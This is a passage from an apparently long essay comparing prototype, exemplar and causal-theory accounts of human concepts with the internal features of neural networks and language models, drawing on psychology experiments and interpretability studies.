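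The match is exact if similarity falls with squared distance, as $e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert q - k_i \rVert^2}$, and all the keys have the same length. Only the factor $e^{q \cdot k_i}$ then varies from key to key, and the other factors cancel when we divide by the total. In a real model, keys differ in length and values are long vectors rather than category labels. A real model also applies attention in many successive layers, so later keys may already combine information from several examples. The formula therefore shows only that a model could use exemplars in the prompt to classify.

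Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and examining how the networks extended categories to new combinations of attributes. Their test was roughly like the following example, which uses colours and sizes in place of the original stimuli. A small red item and a large red item belong to category A, a small blue item belongs to category B, and the task is to classify a large blue item. Colour alone separates the three known items, so someone looking for a simple rule will answer B. But the new item matches the large red item in size and the small blue item in colour, so an exemplar model gives the two categories similar probabilities. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the context model gives B a probability of 0.43.

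Small transformers trained on artificial data mostly followed the rule when they had learned the categories during training, and mostly behaved like exemplar models when the examples were in the prompt. Language models trained on ordinary text often followed rules even when the examples were in the prompt, and larger models did so more. Chan and colleagues suggested that ordinary language contains many simple rules of this kind, and they found that training small transformers on data with similar rules made them more rule-based too.

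The test has a weakness, because an exemplar model can also give more weight to colour. If a mismatch in colour has a similarity of 0.1 and a mismatch in size 0.9, the probability of B rises to 0.83. The response then looks rule-based, although the model still compares the item with three stored instances. Chan and colleagues' results are good evidence that the source of the information affects how a network generalises, but weaker evidence that the network has stopped using instances.

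Later work also suggests that language models do more with a prompt than make narrow comparisons with its examples. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same information either in the prompt or through further training. The models often generalised more flexibly from the prompt, for instance when they had to reverse a relation that the text stated in only one direction.

### Regions around particular internal states

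Other researchers have looked for exemplars in the arrangement of a network's vectors. In *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) studied how BERT learns the grammatical category of a made-up word. They gave made-up words random input vectors and trained only these vectors, on a pair of sentences such as "I saw a wug run" and "that book was very dax!". During training, the vector for "wug" moved towards those of known nouns, and the vector for "dax" moved towards those of known adjectives.

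Misra and Kim then skipped the training and assigned new words to random positions within these regions, using a two-dimensional map of the vectors. BERT could often tell which of two new words fitted a sentence. Its accuracy ranged from 70% for adjectives against verbs to 93% for adjectives against adverbs, where chance was 50%. They argue that something like abstraction can therefore come from encoding exemplars. But a word placed at random in the noun region need not be close to any particular noun, so the result fits equally well with a category that consists of a region around a central point.

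Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses individual internal states as an alternative to SAE features. The method processes a model's internal states in batches, subtracting a common centre from each state and scaling the result to length 1. If a state is within a threshold distance of an existing exemplar, it joins the region around the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar. The researcher sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the distances between sampled states, and a lower percentile gives more and smaller regions. The process stops once a full batch, usually about 16,000 states, produces no new exemplars.

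Each exemplar stays fixed, though the method also records the average of the states in its region. Rumbelow decided against using a running average to build the regions because the average moves as states join, which in her tests often led to huge regions that contained most of the data. An average may also be a state that the model never produces.

She compared the exemplar and the average on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts, such as references to debugging tools. For each concept, she used 144 labelled texts to choose the best region and then tested it on 72 others. A text's score was the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's exemplar or average. The results below are the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it, averaged over the 500 concepts. Chance is 0.5.

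| Distance percentile | Regions | Region average | Single exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

The averages did better at every setting. At their best setting, they also beat SAE features chosen with the same kind of labelled texts (0.911) and came close to a method that computes a direction for each concept directly from labelled texts (0.946).

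Prototypes did better here, but the single exemplars are a poor test of exemplar theory. A full exemplar model adds up an item's similarity to all the stored instances, while this method keeps one instance per region and ignores the rest. Which one it keeps depends on the order of the data. With birds of sizes 1, 2 and 9 and a threshold of 1.5, the exemplars are 1 and 9 if the bird of size 1 comes before the bird of size 2, and 2 and 9 otherwise. A single state also carries details of the text it came from, such as its grammar, which partly cancel out in an average.

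The averages are not a clean test of prototype theory either. Because every state in a region has length 1, a token's cosine similarity to the region's average is proportional to its average cosine similarity to all the region's members. An exemplar model that used cosine similarity and weighted every member of a region equally would therefore rank the texts in the same order. The table shows that many instances work better than one, but not that a summary of them works better than the instances themselves.

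Rumbelow also repeated the process with the data in five different orders and paired up the most similar regions. The paired averages had a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 in the most stable fifth of regions, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 in the least stable fifth. Large regions whose members point in similar directions tended to be more stable. Many regions therefore reflect real clusters in the model's states, but their exact boundaries depend partly on which state came first. The model never uses the exemplars, which are stored in the researcher's list.

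### How each model can imitate the other

Psychologists have had similar trouble separating the theories. Douglas Hintzman applied his multiple-trace theory, an exemplar model that stores no category summaries, to the kind of learning experiment that researchers had used as evidence for such summaries. Nosofsky and Johansen showed that one exemplar model can account for many results that others had attributed to prototypes or rules. Their explanation relies on changes in how much attention people give to each dimension and how sharply they distinguish similar items.

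The effect of sharpness is easy to see with birds of sizes 1, 2 and 9. Let similarity be $e^{-c\,d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two sizes. When $c$ is 1, the bird of size 2 has a much higher summed similarity than the bird of size 4, about 1.37 against 0.02. When $c$ is 0.01, the bird of size 4 is slightly ahead, 2.65 to 2.60. For very small $c$ and $N$ stored items with average $m$,

$$\sum_i e^{-c\,(x - x_i)^2} \approx N - c\sum_i (x - x_i)^2 = N - cN(x - m)^2 - c\sum_i (x_i - m)^2$$

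The last term doesn't depend on the new item, so the exemplar model ranks items by their distance from the average, as a prototype model does, and differs from a prototype model only in what it stores.

Prototype models with more than one prototype per category can imitate exemplar models too. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that such a model becomes the context model in certain cases where each prototype corresponds to one instance. Zubek and Kuncheva conclude that, mathematically, the theories differ only in how many points they use to represent a category. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) describes the same range statistically. A prototype model assumes that a category's members follow a distribution with a fixed shape, such as a bell curve around the average.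 An exemplar model builds the distribution from the individual members, and a mixture of several bell curves lies between the two.

Extra parameters make the theories still harder to tell apart. Some versions of the generalized context model raise each category's summed similarity to a power. With a power of 2, summed similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 give probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. Navarro's *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process* discusses interpretations of this parameter at three levels: how people decide, how similar an item is to a category, and how people represent the category. A good fit to people's choices doesn't determine which interpretation is right.

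The same problem affects attempts to understand networks from the order in which they learn things. In 2026 Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning tracked which words GPT-2 Small predicted after different verbs as it trained. The model began to distinguish classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within a class. A simple model that counted words showed the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstractions first.

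Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, produced both orders with learners that only memorise. Their learners keep a separate record for each verb and share nothing between verbs, so they can't represent classes. After $n$ observations of words that follow a verb, one of these learners gives a word $t$ the probability

$$\hat{P}(t) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

where $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary and $k$ controls how cautious the learner is. In the simulations, $V$ was 1,000, so every word starts with a probability of 0.001. If $k$ is 0.001, a single observation raises a word's probability to about 0.5. If $k$ is 1, it rises only to about 0.002.

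When $k$ was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of the simulations. When $k$ was 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70% of them. This is partly because of how the researchers detected the differences. The test for classes checks only whether verbs of the same class are more similar to each other than to other verbs, so it can detect very small differences. The test for individual verbs requires the differences to reach a fixed size, which takes longer if the learner is cautious.

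The simulations show that the order of learning is not enough to identify an abstraction. They don't show that GPT-2 is a memoriser, because they used artificial verbs and learners that can't generalise from one verb to another, whereas language models clearly can. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether the distinction makes sense for networks. Part of what a network learns about "give" is what the verb has in common with "sell", so its knowledge of the class may not be separate from its knowledge of the verb.

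### Evidence that could separate a summary from instances

Taylor, Cortese and colleagues warn in *How do we generalize?* (2021) that successful generalisation does not show which mechanism produced it. A person could give the same answer by forming a summary while learning or by combining separate memories only when a question requires it. With networks, researchers have the advantage of being able to change the training data and intervene on internal states.

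Removing some instances and seeing which responses change would help distinguish the two theories. Suppose we remove the bird of size 2 from the set of sizes 1, 2 and 9. In the exemplar model with $e^{-d}$, the summed similarity of a new bird of size 2 falls from 1.37 to 0.37, while that of a bird of size 9 hardly changes. In the prototype model, the average moves from 4 to 5, so the response to a bird of size 2 falls from 0.14 to 0.05 and the response to one of size 9 rises from 0.007 to 0.018. Exemplar theory therefore predicts mostly local changes, while prototype theory predicts changes across the whole category, including increases on the side of the average opposite the removed instance.

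Researchers could train two small networks, one without any text about seabirds, and compare their typicality scores for the remaining birds. They would need to remove a group because removing one bird from a large dataset would hardly change the average. They would also have to check that both networks represented the other birds similarly, since removing text could change the measure of similarity as well as the stored information. If similarity falls off slowly with distance compared with the spread of the category, the prototype and exemplar theories would again make nearly the same prediction.

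Prompts allow a more direct test. Researchers could let a model process labelled examples and then block its access to them in the later layers. If it can still classify a new item, the earlier layers must have passed on the information it needs. In 2023, Roee Hendel and colleagues found evidence of this kind by giving language models prompts with examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and copying a single internal vector from them into a prompt that had no examples. The models could then often do the task. The vector could therefore partly replace a set of instances, though it summarised a task rather than a category such as birds. No one seems to have run a version with typical and atypical category members, which could show whether the vector behaves like their average.

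Neither experiment would distinguish the prototype account from the exemplar account for a single SAE feature whose weights are a sum of training states. Before the ReLU, removing a training state changes the comparison with the sum and the total of the separate comparisons by the same amount. The two accounts can make different predictions only where similarity enters nonlinearly, as in attention or in a group of features that together cover a category.

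## Theories: whether features carry causal and explanatory knowledge

Prototype and exemplar theories both need to explain which resemblances matter. In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity can't explain this, and that people rely instead on beliefs about how the world works. If they were right, a feature that only measured resemblance to a prototype or to stored examples would lack part of what makes a human category coherent.

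### Murphy and Medin's argument

Some categories seem to hang together better than others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* contrasts otters, whose shared ancestry explains much of how they look and behave, with the things within 100 feet of the Eiffel Tower. Murphy and Medin's argument that similarity can't explain the difference runs roughly as follows:

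1. Any two things have endlessly many attributes in common. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kg, and neither can hear well.
2. Two things are therefore similar only relative to a choice of attributes and of weights for them.
3. Similarity doesn't determine this choice.
4. People's knowledge of how attributes relate to one another, and especially of what causes what, does determine it.
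5. So similarity alone can't explain why a category hangs together.

Medin later illustrated the second step by noting that a zebra would be more similar to a barber pole than to a horse if stripes had enough weight.

The fourth step is the easiest to challenge. Rosch thought attributes come in natural clusters (feathers go with wings), so people could find categories by looking for the gaps between clusters. Bloch-Mullins (2018) replies in *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality* with the example of the early numerical taxonomists, biologists who tried to classify organisms without any theory by giving all their biological attributes equal weight. There seemed to be endless ways to divide an organism into attributes, and no reason to prefer one. An attribute's usefulness also depends on which categories are being compared, since fur helps to tell cats from birds but not from dogs.

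Some experimental evidence supports the fourth step for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which people learned made-up categories from lists of attributes. They learned a category much more easily when its attributes made sense together, as with a white, heavily insulated vehicle with treads that drives on glaciers.

Training sets a network's weights, so a feature's encoder specifies which respects count toward similarity. The question is whether that training also gave the network causal knowledge.

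### Keil's horses, raccoons and skunks

In experiments published in 1989, Frank Keil asked children and adults about animals whose appearance conflicted with their origins. In one set, he described an animal that looked and acted like a horse but turned out to have the insides of a cow, cow parents and cow babies. Five-year-olds thought it was a horse. Seven-year-olds were more likely to think it was a cow, and adults were nearly certain.

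In another set, the animal itself changed. A raccoon acquired black fur, a white stripe and implanted glands that made it smell like a skunk. JoVE's *categories and inductive inferences*, a guide to the method, describes telling the story step by step and then asking the child what the animal is. A child who calls it a skunk because of the stripe and smell scores 1. An undecided answer, such as JoVE's example "a rac-unk or a skoon", scores 2, and a child who insists that the animal is still a raccoon scores 3.

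Five-year-olds accepted that the raccoon had become a skunk, seven-year-olds were more resistant, and nine-year-olds were nearly sure that such a change was impossible. The finding that children think an animal born a skunk remains a skunk therefore applies to older children. But even the five-year-olds strongly resisted the idea that an animal could become a plant.

A similarity-based account could explain the older children's answers by giving parentage and insides more weight than looks. But it would need different weights for artifacts, because older children and adults generally accept that a tire cut up and remade as a shoe is a shoe. Theory-theory explains both judgements by what people believe about origins. They believe that an animal's parents and insides cause its appearance, but that an artifact's kind depends on what someone made it to be.

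### Causes, effects and combinations

If people weight attributes by their causal role, causes should matter more than effects. Ahn and colleagues (2000), in *Causal status as a determinant of feature centrality*, taught people a new category with three typical attributes, where the first caused the second and the second caused the third. The participants then rated how likely new objects were to belong to the category. Ratings were lowest for objects missing the first attribute, higher for those missing the second, and highest for those missing the third.

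Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked people how good an example each object was. Causal beliefs can therefore produce differences in typicality, which prototype theory attributes to resemblance. The pattern was weaker when people rated similarity than when they classified, so they seem to use causal knowledge less when judging similarity.

Rehder, in *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. People represent a category as a network of causes and effects, and they judge an item by how likely the network is to produce its combination of attributes. Each root cause is present with probability $c$. A cause that is present produces its effect with probability $m$, and background causes produce the effect with probability $b$. If $n$ of an effect's causes are present, then

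$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1-b)(1-m)^n$$

For example, people believe that birds can nest in trees because they can fly. Let $c = 0.9$ for flying, $m = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$. The probability that an animal flies and nests in trees is $0.9 \times 0.82$, or about 0.74. The probability that it does neither, like an ostrich, is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The probability that it nests in trees but can't fly is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The ostrich is therefore a more plausible bird than a flightless animal that nests in trees, although it has fewer of the typical attributes.

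Rehder tested the model on 108 students with six invented categories, such as Lake Victoria shrimp. Each category had four attributes, for instance a high quantity of a neurotransmitter and a long-lasting flight response. A third of the students learned that one attribute caused the other three, a third learned that three attributes caused the fourth, and the rest learned nothing about causes. All the students then rated the 16 possible combinations of attributes for category membership, from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the average ratings.

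| Attributes present | One cause, three effects | No causal information |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 90.8 | 75.6 |
| None | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| Only the cause | 44.5 | 67.0 |
| Only the three effects | 39.4 | 67.6 |

Students who knew the causes rated an item with three of the four attributes lower than an item with none. They also rated both items in the top two rows higher than both items in the bottom two. No weighted sum of the attributes can produce this order, because each attribute appears once in each pair of rows, so the two pairs of sums must have the same total. Applying ReLU to the sums doesn't help, since it never reverses an order.

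A feature whose only inputs were these four attributes therefore couldn't reproduce the ratings. But a feature's input in a language model is a state that earlier layers have processed, and that state might include a dimension for whether cause and effect agree. Rehder considered a similar account of people, in which they store extra cues for each pair of attributes. It explains the ratings above, but not some ratings from students who had learned about three causes of one effect. When the effect was present, the first cause raised the average rating by about 30 points and each further cause raised it by about 17, which fits the belief that one cause is enough to explain the effect.

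In the same group, the effect had more weight than any of its three causes, so causes don't always outweigh effects. One possible reason is that the effect was part of three causal links, while each cause was part of only one. The students had read about the causes but hadn't seen any members of the category. Their ratings show that people can use a causal model to classify things when they are given one, but don't show that people have such a model for every category.

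### Three things "causal" can mean

When researchers call a feature causal, they usually mean that it has effects inside the model. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge, so the feature affects the output. Any feature the model uses is causal in this sense, including one that detects odd numbers.

A feature can also represent something that has causes in the world, such as a runny nose, even if the model has no information about what those causes are.

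Theory-theory also requires that the links between features encode how properties in the world cause one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff say that a theory has a causal structure, explains the evidence, and supports claims about what would happen in other circumstances. For example, someone with even a crude theory of flu knows that killing the virus would clear up the runny nose, but that a decongestant would dry up the nose without killing the virus.

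A virus feature and a runny-nose feature might be linked only because texts mention viruses and runny noses together, so the link doesn't establish that a model has causal knowledge. The link can also run in the opposite direction from the causation. When a model infers a virus from a description of a runny nose, the runny-nose feature affects the virus feature, although the virus causes the runny nose. To find out what the link represents, researchers would need to change the situation that the text describes. For instance, they could add that the patient took a decongestant and check whether the virus feature stays active and the model still predicts that other people will catch the infection.

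### Keil's test applied to features

Keil's experiment suggests a similar test for categories. A model could read a story in which surgeons make an animal born a skunk look and behave like a cat. Researchers would then measure the model's skunk and cat features at a neutral word, such as "it", and ask the model what the animal's offspring will be. The similarity-based account in the table is one on which category membership depends mostly on appearance and behaviour.

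| Measurement | Similarity-based account | Theory-theory |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk feature after the operation | Weak | Strong |
| Cat feature after the operation | Strong | Weak, apart from descriptions of its looks |
| Predicted offspring | Kittens | Baby skunks |
| Shoe feature after a tire becomes a shoe | Strong, like the cat feature | Strong, unlike the cat feature |

The words "skunk" and "cat" would activate the skunk and cat features wherever they appear, so the story should use each word equally often. A second version should turn a cat into a skunk. Stories about less familiar animals would also help, because a model's training data may include descriptions of Keil's experiments.

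A network could still pass by giving a large fixed weight to parentage. A harder story could separate parentage from genes, which are the reason parentage matters. Suppose scientists replace all the genes in a fertilised skunk egg with a cat's. The resulting animal has skunk parents, but anyone who understands why animals resemble their parents will expect it to have kittens. Researchers could then test whether the model uses its skunk or cat feature to make its prediction by suppressing that feature and seeing whether the prediction changes.

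No one seems to have published this test on features. The closest work records only models' answers. In 2023 Siying Zhang and colleagues gave language models stories in which things change, as in Keil's experiments. A thing's function and composition affected the models' classifications more than its appearance did. This fits theory-theory better than the view that models classify by similarity in appearance, but a model could have learned such answers from text in which people express the same beliefs.

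### Tests of causal reasoning

Researchers have studied models' causal reasoning in more detail with a task that Rehder and Michael Waldmann had given to 48 students. Participants read about two independent causes of one effect. In one version, big cities and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. Participants are then told the values of some variables and estimate the probability of another, from 0 to 100.

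The most informative questions concern explaining away. If the effect is present, discovering one cause should make the other less likely, because one cause is enough to explain the effect. In Rehder's model with $c = 0.5$, $m = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, the probability of one cause given the effect is 0.89 when the other cause is absent and 0.54 when the other cause is present. Simple association predicts the opposite change, since things that go together should make each other more likely.

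*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with the students. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away, and their answers had rank correlations of about 0.63 with the students'. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead treated each cause as evidence for the other, and their correlations were lower, at 0.46 and 0.37.

Newer models do better. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most explained away more strongly than the students, whose estimates of one cause fell by only about 10 points when they learned that the other was present. Most also treated the two causes as independent when they had no information about the effect, whereas people tend to treat one cause as a sign of the other. Some prompts replaced the variable names with random strings such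 as "u8jzPde0Ig". Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, but asking them to reason step by step largely restored it.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their estimates near the middle. They also seemed to allow for causes that the task didn't mention, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), a study of the same tasks, notes that the prompts didn't say whether to consider other causes. Some of the difference may therefore come from how models and people interpreted the instructions.

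The results are good evidence that recent models can reason with a causal structure that the prompt describes. They are much less informative about what a bird feature contributes, because the prompt supplied the causal links. A model that reasons correctly about "u8jzPde0Ig" can't be using stored knowledge of what it causes. Support for theory-theory would require evidence that models also use their own causal knowledge when they reason about categories like birds or flu.

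### Extending a new property to other members

Another way to study what people know about categories is to tell them that one kind of animal has an unfamiliar property and ask which other kinds have it. People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are less sure about whales. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) used such questions to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 11 known patterns in human judgements about mammals, birds and vehicles, in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*. GPT-4 matched people on most of the patterns, while GPT-3.5 often did not.

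GPT-4's one clear failure was on cases where extra evidence should weaken a conclusion. If flies have some property, bees may well have it too. But if flies and orangutans both have it, people think the property probably isn't special to insects and become less confident about bees. This inference resembles reasoning about why the animals have the property, so it may depend on something like a theory.

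Even a perfect match would be weak evidence for theories, though. An older psychological model reproduces all 11 patterns from similarities between animals and a hierarchy of categories, without causal beliefs. The questions also used properties that people know nothing about, so people could make little use of causal knowledge in answering them. A better test would use properties that spread in a known way. If carrots carry a bacterium, rabbits could catch it by eating them, even though rabbits look nothing like carrots.

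Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, showed that models can learn from shared attributes alone to extend a property from one thing to another. They invented eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree, so that things on nearby branches had more attributes in common. They mixed sentences about these attributes into the ordinary training text of several small language models. For a given thing, a model then gave a higher probability to a new property it had learned about the closest neighbour than to properties it had learned about more distant things.

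When the researchers removed the shared attributes, this difference disappeared. The tree contained no causal relations, so a model that extends a property from robins to sparrows may be relying entirely on what the two have in common. With the same amount of data, the larger models showed a weaker effect. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that these models memorised individual facts too quickly to need the categories.

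### Orbits and a diagnosis

A network can also predict events accurately without learning what causes them. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's mechanics, since the force follows from the masses and positions, but its predictions were poor. The equations the researchers found to fit these predictions made little physical sense and varied from one sample of solar systems to another.

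Astronomers predicted orbits before Newton explained them, so predicting them accurately doesn't require knowledge of forces. This network was trained only on positions, whereas language models are also trained on textbooks that explain why planets move as they do. The study gives us reason not to infer causal knowledge from accurate predictions alone, but it doesn't show that language models lack causal knowledge.

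Circuit tracing, which maps how features affect one another while a model processes a prompt, gives more direct evidence about the links. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with features from a type of transcoder. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Features for these findings activated features for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and these activated features for its other signs. The model suggested checking for visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, it suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a bile duct or gallbladder problem.

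This arrangement resembles Rehder's categories with one cause and three effects. The intervention shows that the pre-eclampsia features affected the answer and weren't just active alongside it. But medical texts list the signs of pre-eclampsia together, so a model that had learned only which findings go together could have the same circuit. To test whether the links represent causes, one could tell the model that the woman's blood pressure is normal because she has taken a drug that lowers it. If they do, the pre-eclampsia features should stay active despite the normal reading, and the model should not predict that the drug has cured her.

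### Whether unifying different descriptions takes a theory

Even without causal links, a feature might serve some of the functions of a theory by grouping things that look nothing alike. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that features give models a basic kind of conceptual understanding. A text might call the Golden Gate Bridge an Art Deco marvel or San Francisco's most famous landmark, and a photograph might show it from any angle. A model that connects all of these with one feature can use what it has learned from one description when it processes another.

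A photograph and a sentence don't look alike, so similarity in appearance can't explain this, but they can be similar in what text is likely to come next. Beckmann and Queloz themselves say that training leads a model to draw a distinction only if doing so improves its predictions. On this account, prediction error determines which attributes count, which is the role Murphy and Medin gave to theories. Some connectionist psychologists think this kind of learning can explain why categories are coherent.

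Training might still favour attributes that are causes, since a cause helps to predict many effects. A feature could then weight causes more heavily than effects, as Ahn's participants did, even if nothing in the network represented them as causes. The feature would be measuring similarity, with weights that reflect causal facts about the world.

Bloch-Mullins would combine theory and similarity rather than choose between them. She argues that people need causal knowledge to select the attributes that matter, and similarity to apply that knowledge to new cases. A category's members rarely have exactly the same causal structure, so people have to judge when two structures are similar enough. A feature could combine the two in the same way, but it would have to respond to changes in causes, and activating on many descriptions of one bridge doesn't show that it does.

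Beckmann and Queloz's scheme allows for this distinction. Besides conceptual understanding, it includes understanding of facts, which consists of links between features, and understanding of principles, in which a circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts. Theory-theory seems to need at least the links and probably the principles, so by their own account a feature by itself is not a theory. They also say that the bridge feature activates reliably on references to the bridge. Anthropic's later test covered three other features, which were inactive on most passages about their subjects, so features may unify descriptions less completely than Beckmann and Queloz suggest.

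### The holism objection

Some versions of theory-theory imply that no single feature could be a concept, however well its activations matched the category. On these versions, a concept's identity depends on its place in a theory. The concept of a skunk, for instance, depends on its relations to the concepts of parents, insides and growth. A feature is a single direction, and its relations to other features depend on the rest of the network.

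An older, related objection from philosophy is that if a theory determines its concepts, changing the theory changes the concepts. A child who knows little biology would have a different concept of life from an adult's, and it would be hard to say how the two could agree or disagree about what is alive. Someone who gave up a theory might be unable to state the belief she had rejected, because she would no longer have the concepts to express it. For networks, this would mean that further training could change every concept in a model, and that two models with different training could never have the same concept of a bird.

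Gopnik and Meltzoff accept much of this conclusion and think young children may be partly incomprehensible to adults. Others, such as Susan Carey, distinguish the part of a concept that changes with the theory from the part that stays the same, such as what the concept refers to.

A simpler reply is that a concept can appear in a theory without depending on it for its identity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the weak version of theory-theory and notes that the objection doesn't affect it. Laurence and Margolis similarly propose that a concept is a representation without internal structure that is linked to several kinds of information. A skunk feature could be such a representation, linked to information about how skunks look and reproduce. But if so, its activation strength wouldn't reveal a theory, and perhaps not a prototype or a set of exemplars either.

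The structureless part would also help with the pet fish problem, which affects theories as much as it affects prototypes. People know that pet fish live in bowls and eat flakes, and this doesn't follow from a theory of pets and a theory of fish. If a concept has a fixed part that combines and a body of information that doesn't, people can understand "pet fish" from its parts and learn separately that pet fish eat flakes.

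The remaining option is to treat the concept as a whole causal model, with several features and the links between them. This gives up the idea that one feature can be a concept, but it gives researchers something to test, such as the pre-eclampsia circuit. They would have to decide where the model ends. Pre-eclampsia affects blood pressure, which depends on the heart and the arteries, and each of these has causes and effects of its own. If every link counts, the concept of pre-eclampsia includes most of medicine and the holism objection returns. Neither theory-theory nor circuit tracing has an agreed way to decide which links to leave out.

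## Accounts on which one learned network produces all three patterns

The three theories disagree about what people store, but each assumes that it is something identifiable. A trained network has no separate place for a summary, a set of instances or a causal theory. It has only its weights, and every training example has changed them a little. Some researchers therefore think the three-way choice is misplaced. On their view, one network can respond most strongly to typical birds, retain the fact that canaries in particular sing, and give more weight to the attributes that matter for each kind of thing. (Pluralists, by contrast, think that people store several kinds of information side by side.)

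### Rogers and McClelland's network

In *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2008) summarise the most developed account of this kind, which they set out in a 2004 book. Their network, based on a design by the psychologist David Rumelhart, answers simple questions about living things. In the basic version, one group of input units stands for eight items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and another for four relations (*is a*, *is*, *can* and *has*). When the units for *canary* and *can* are on, the correct outputs are *grow*, *move*, *fly* and *sing*. The item units feed first into a small separate layer, and the pattern of activity there is the network's representation of the canary.

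The weights start small and random, so the network at first represents all eight items almost identically. As gradient descent reduces the network's errors, items with similar attributes gradually come to have similar representations. Plants separate from animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one species from another.

Attributes that vary together, a pattern Rogers and McClelland call coherent covariation, drive these changes. Robins and canaries have wings, feathers and beaks, and salmon have none. The errors on all three attributes therefore push the canary's representation in the same direction, towards the robin's and away from the salmon's. The errors on an attribute like *red*, scattered among birds, fish and flowers, push in different directions and mostly cancel out. In one simulation, the network learned the attributes that occurred together faster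 than the scattered ones, even though every attribute occurred equally often.

They propose that coherent covariation can replace the theories that Murphy and Medin thought people needed to decide which attributes matter. In another simulation, all the trees were large and all the flowers small, while brightness varied within both groups. Among the animals, brightness separated birds from fish and size didn't. After training, the network grouped new plants by size and new animals by brightness. It had learned to weight the same attribute differently in different domains without being given a theory of plants or animals.

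The same process could explain why older children resist the idea that a raccoon can become a skunk. Visible attributes dominate at first, but insides and parentage come to matter more as children learn how many other attributes go with them.

### Correlations and causes

The journal printed other researchers' replies alongside the summary. Gary Marcus and Frank Keil called the models underconstrained, incomplete and psychologically implausible. Keil had long argued that people treat a correlation as important only if it makes causal sense to them. For example, Medin and Edward Shoben reported in 1988 that people consider bananas and boomerangs equally likely to be curved, but think a straight boomerang is a worse example of a boomerang than a straight banana is of a banana. The belief that a boomerang needs its curve to fly properly would explain this difference, but the frequency of curves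 would not. Rogers and McClelland could answer that a boomerang's curve varies together with how it flies, so coherent covariation predicts the same result.

These accounts have more difficulty with cases where two causal theories predict the same correlations. Suppose that in a table of animals, the ones that fly are exactly the ones that nest in trees. The table would look the same whether flying allowed the animals to nest in trees or nesting in trees led them to fly, and a network trained on it would learn the same weights either way. But the two theories make different predictions about where a bird will nest after someone clips its wings.

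Rogers and McClelland suggested that people learn about causes from how events unfold over time, and that networks trained on sequences of events could do so too. Their own simulations contained no such sequences, but in 2007 McClelland and Richard Thompson modelled an experiment in which children watch two blocks set off a machine together. If one block then doesn't set off the machine alone, young children usually conclude that the other block is the cause. If it does, four-year-olds become less sure about the other block. A network trained to predict the machine's behaviour reproduced the main pattern.

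That network had better data than a table of attributes, because putting a block on a machine is an intervention. The result weakens the claim that learning from covariation can't produce causal judgements, though it falls far short of an explanation of why animals resemble their parents.

Leonidas Doumas and Lindsey Richland objected that the approach lacks structured representations of relations. Causal beliefs seem to need these, since "viruses cause runny noses" and "runny noses cause viruses" involve the same two things in different roles. Rogers and McClelland's network takes a relation as input, but only to select which of a single item's attributes to output.

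Jesse Snedeker pointed out that the model's concepts could be in either of two places. They could be the input and output units, in which case the network has all of them from the start and training only adds knowledge about them. Or they could be the patterns in the hidden layers, which training changes. The second reading is closer to how researchers think of SAE features, which they extract from a network's internal state.

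### A worked example with four animals

Simulations show how a network groups items, but they don't prove that it had to group them that way. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli proved this for a simpler kind of network. They removed the nonlinear steps, such as ReLU, so the network multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by a second. Training such a network to predict the attributes of objects leads it to the singular value decomposition, a standard piece of algebra.

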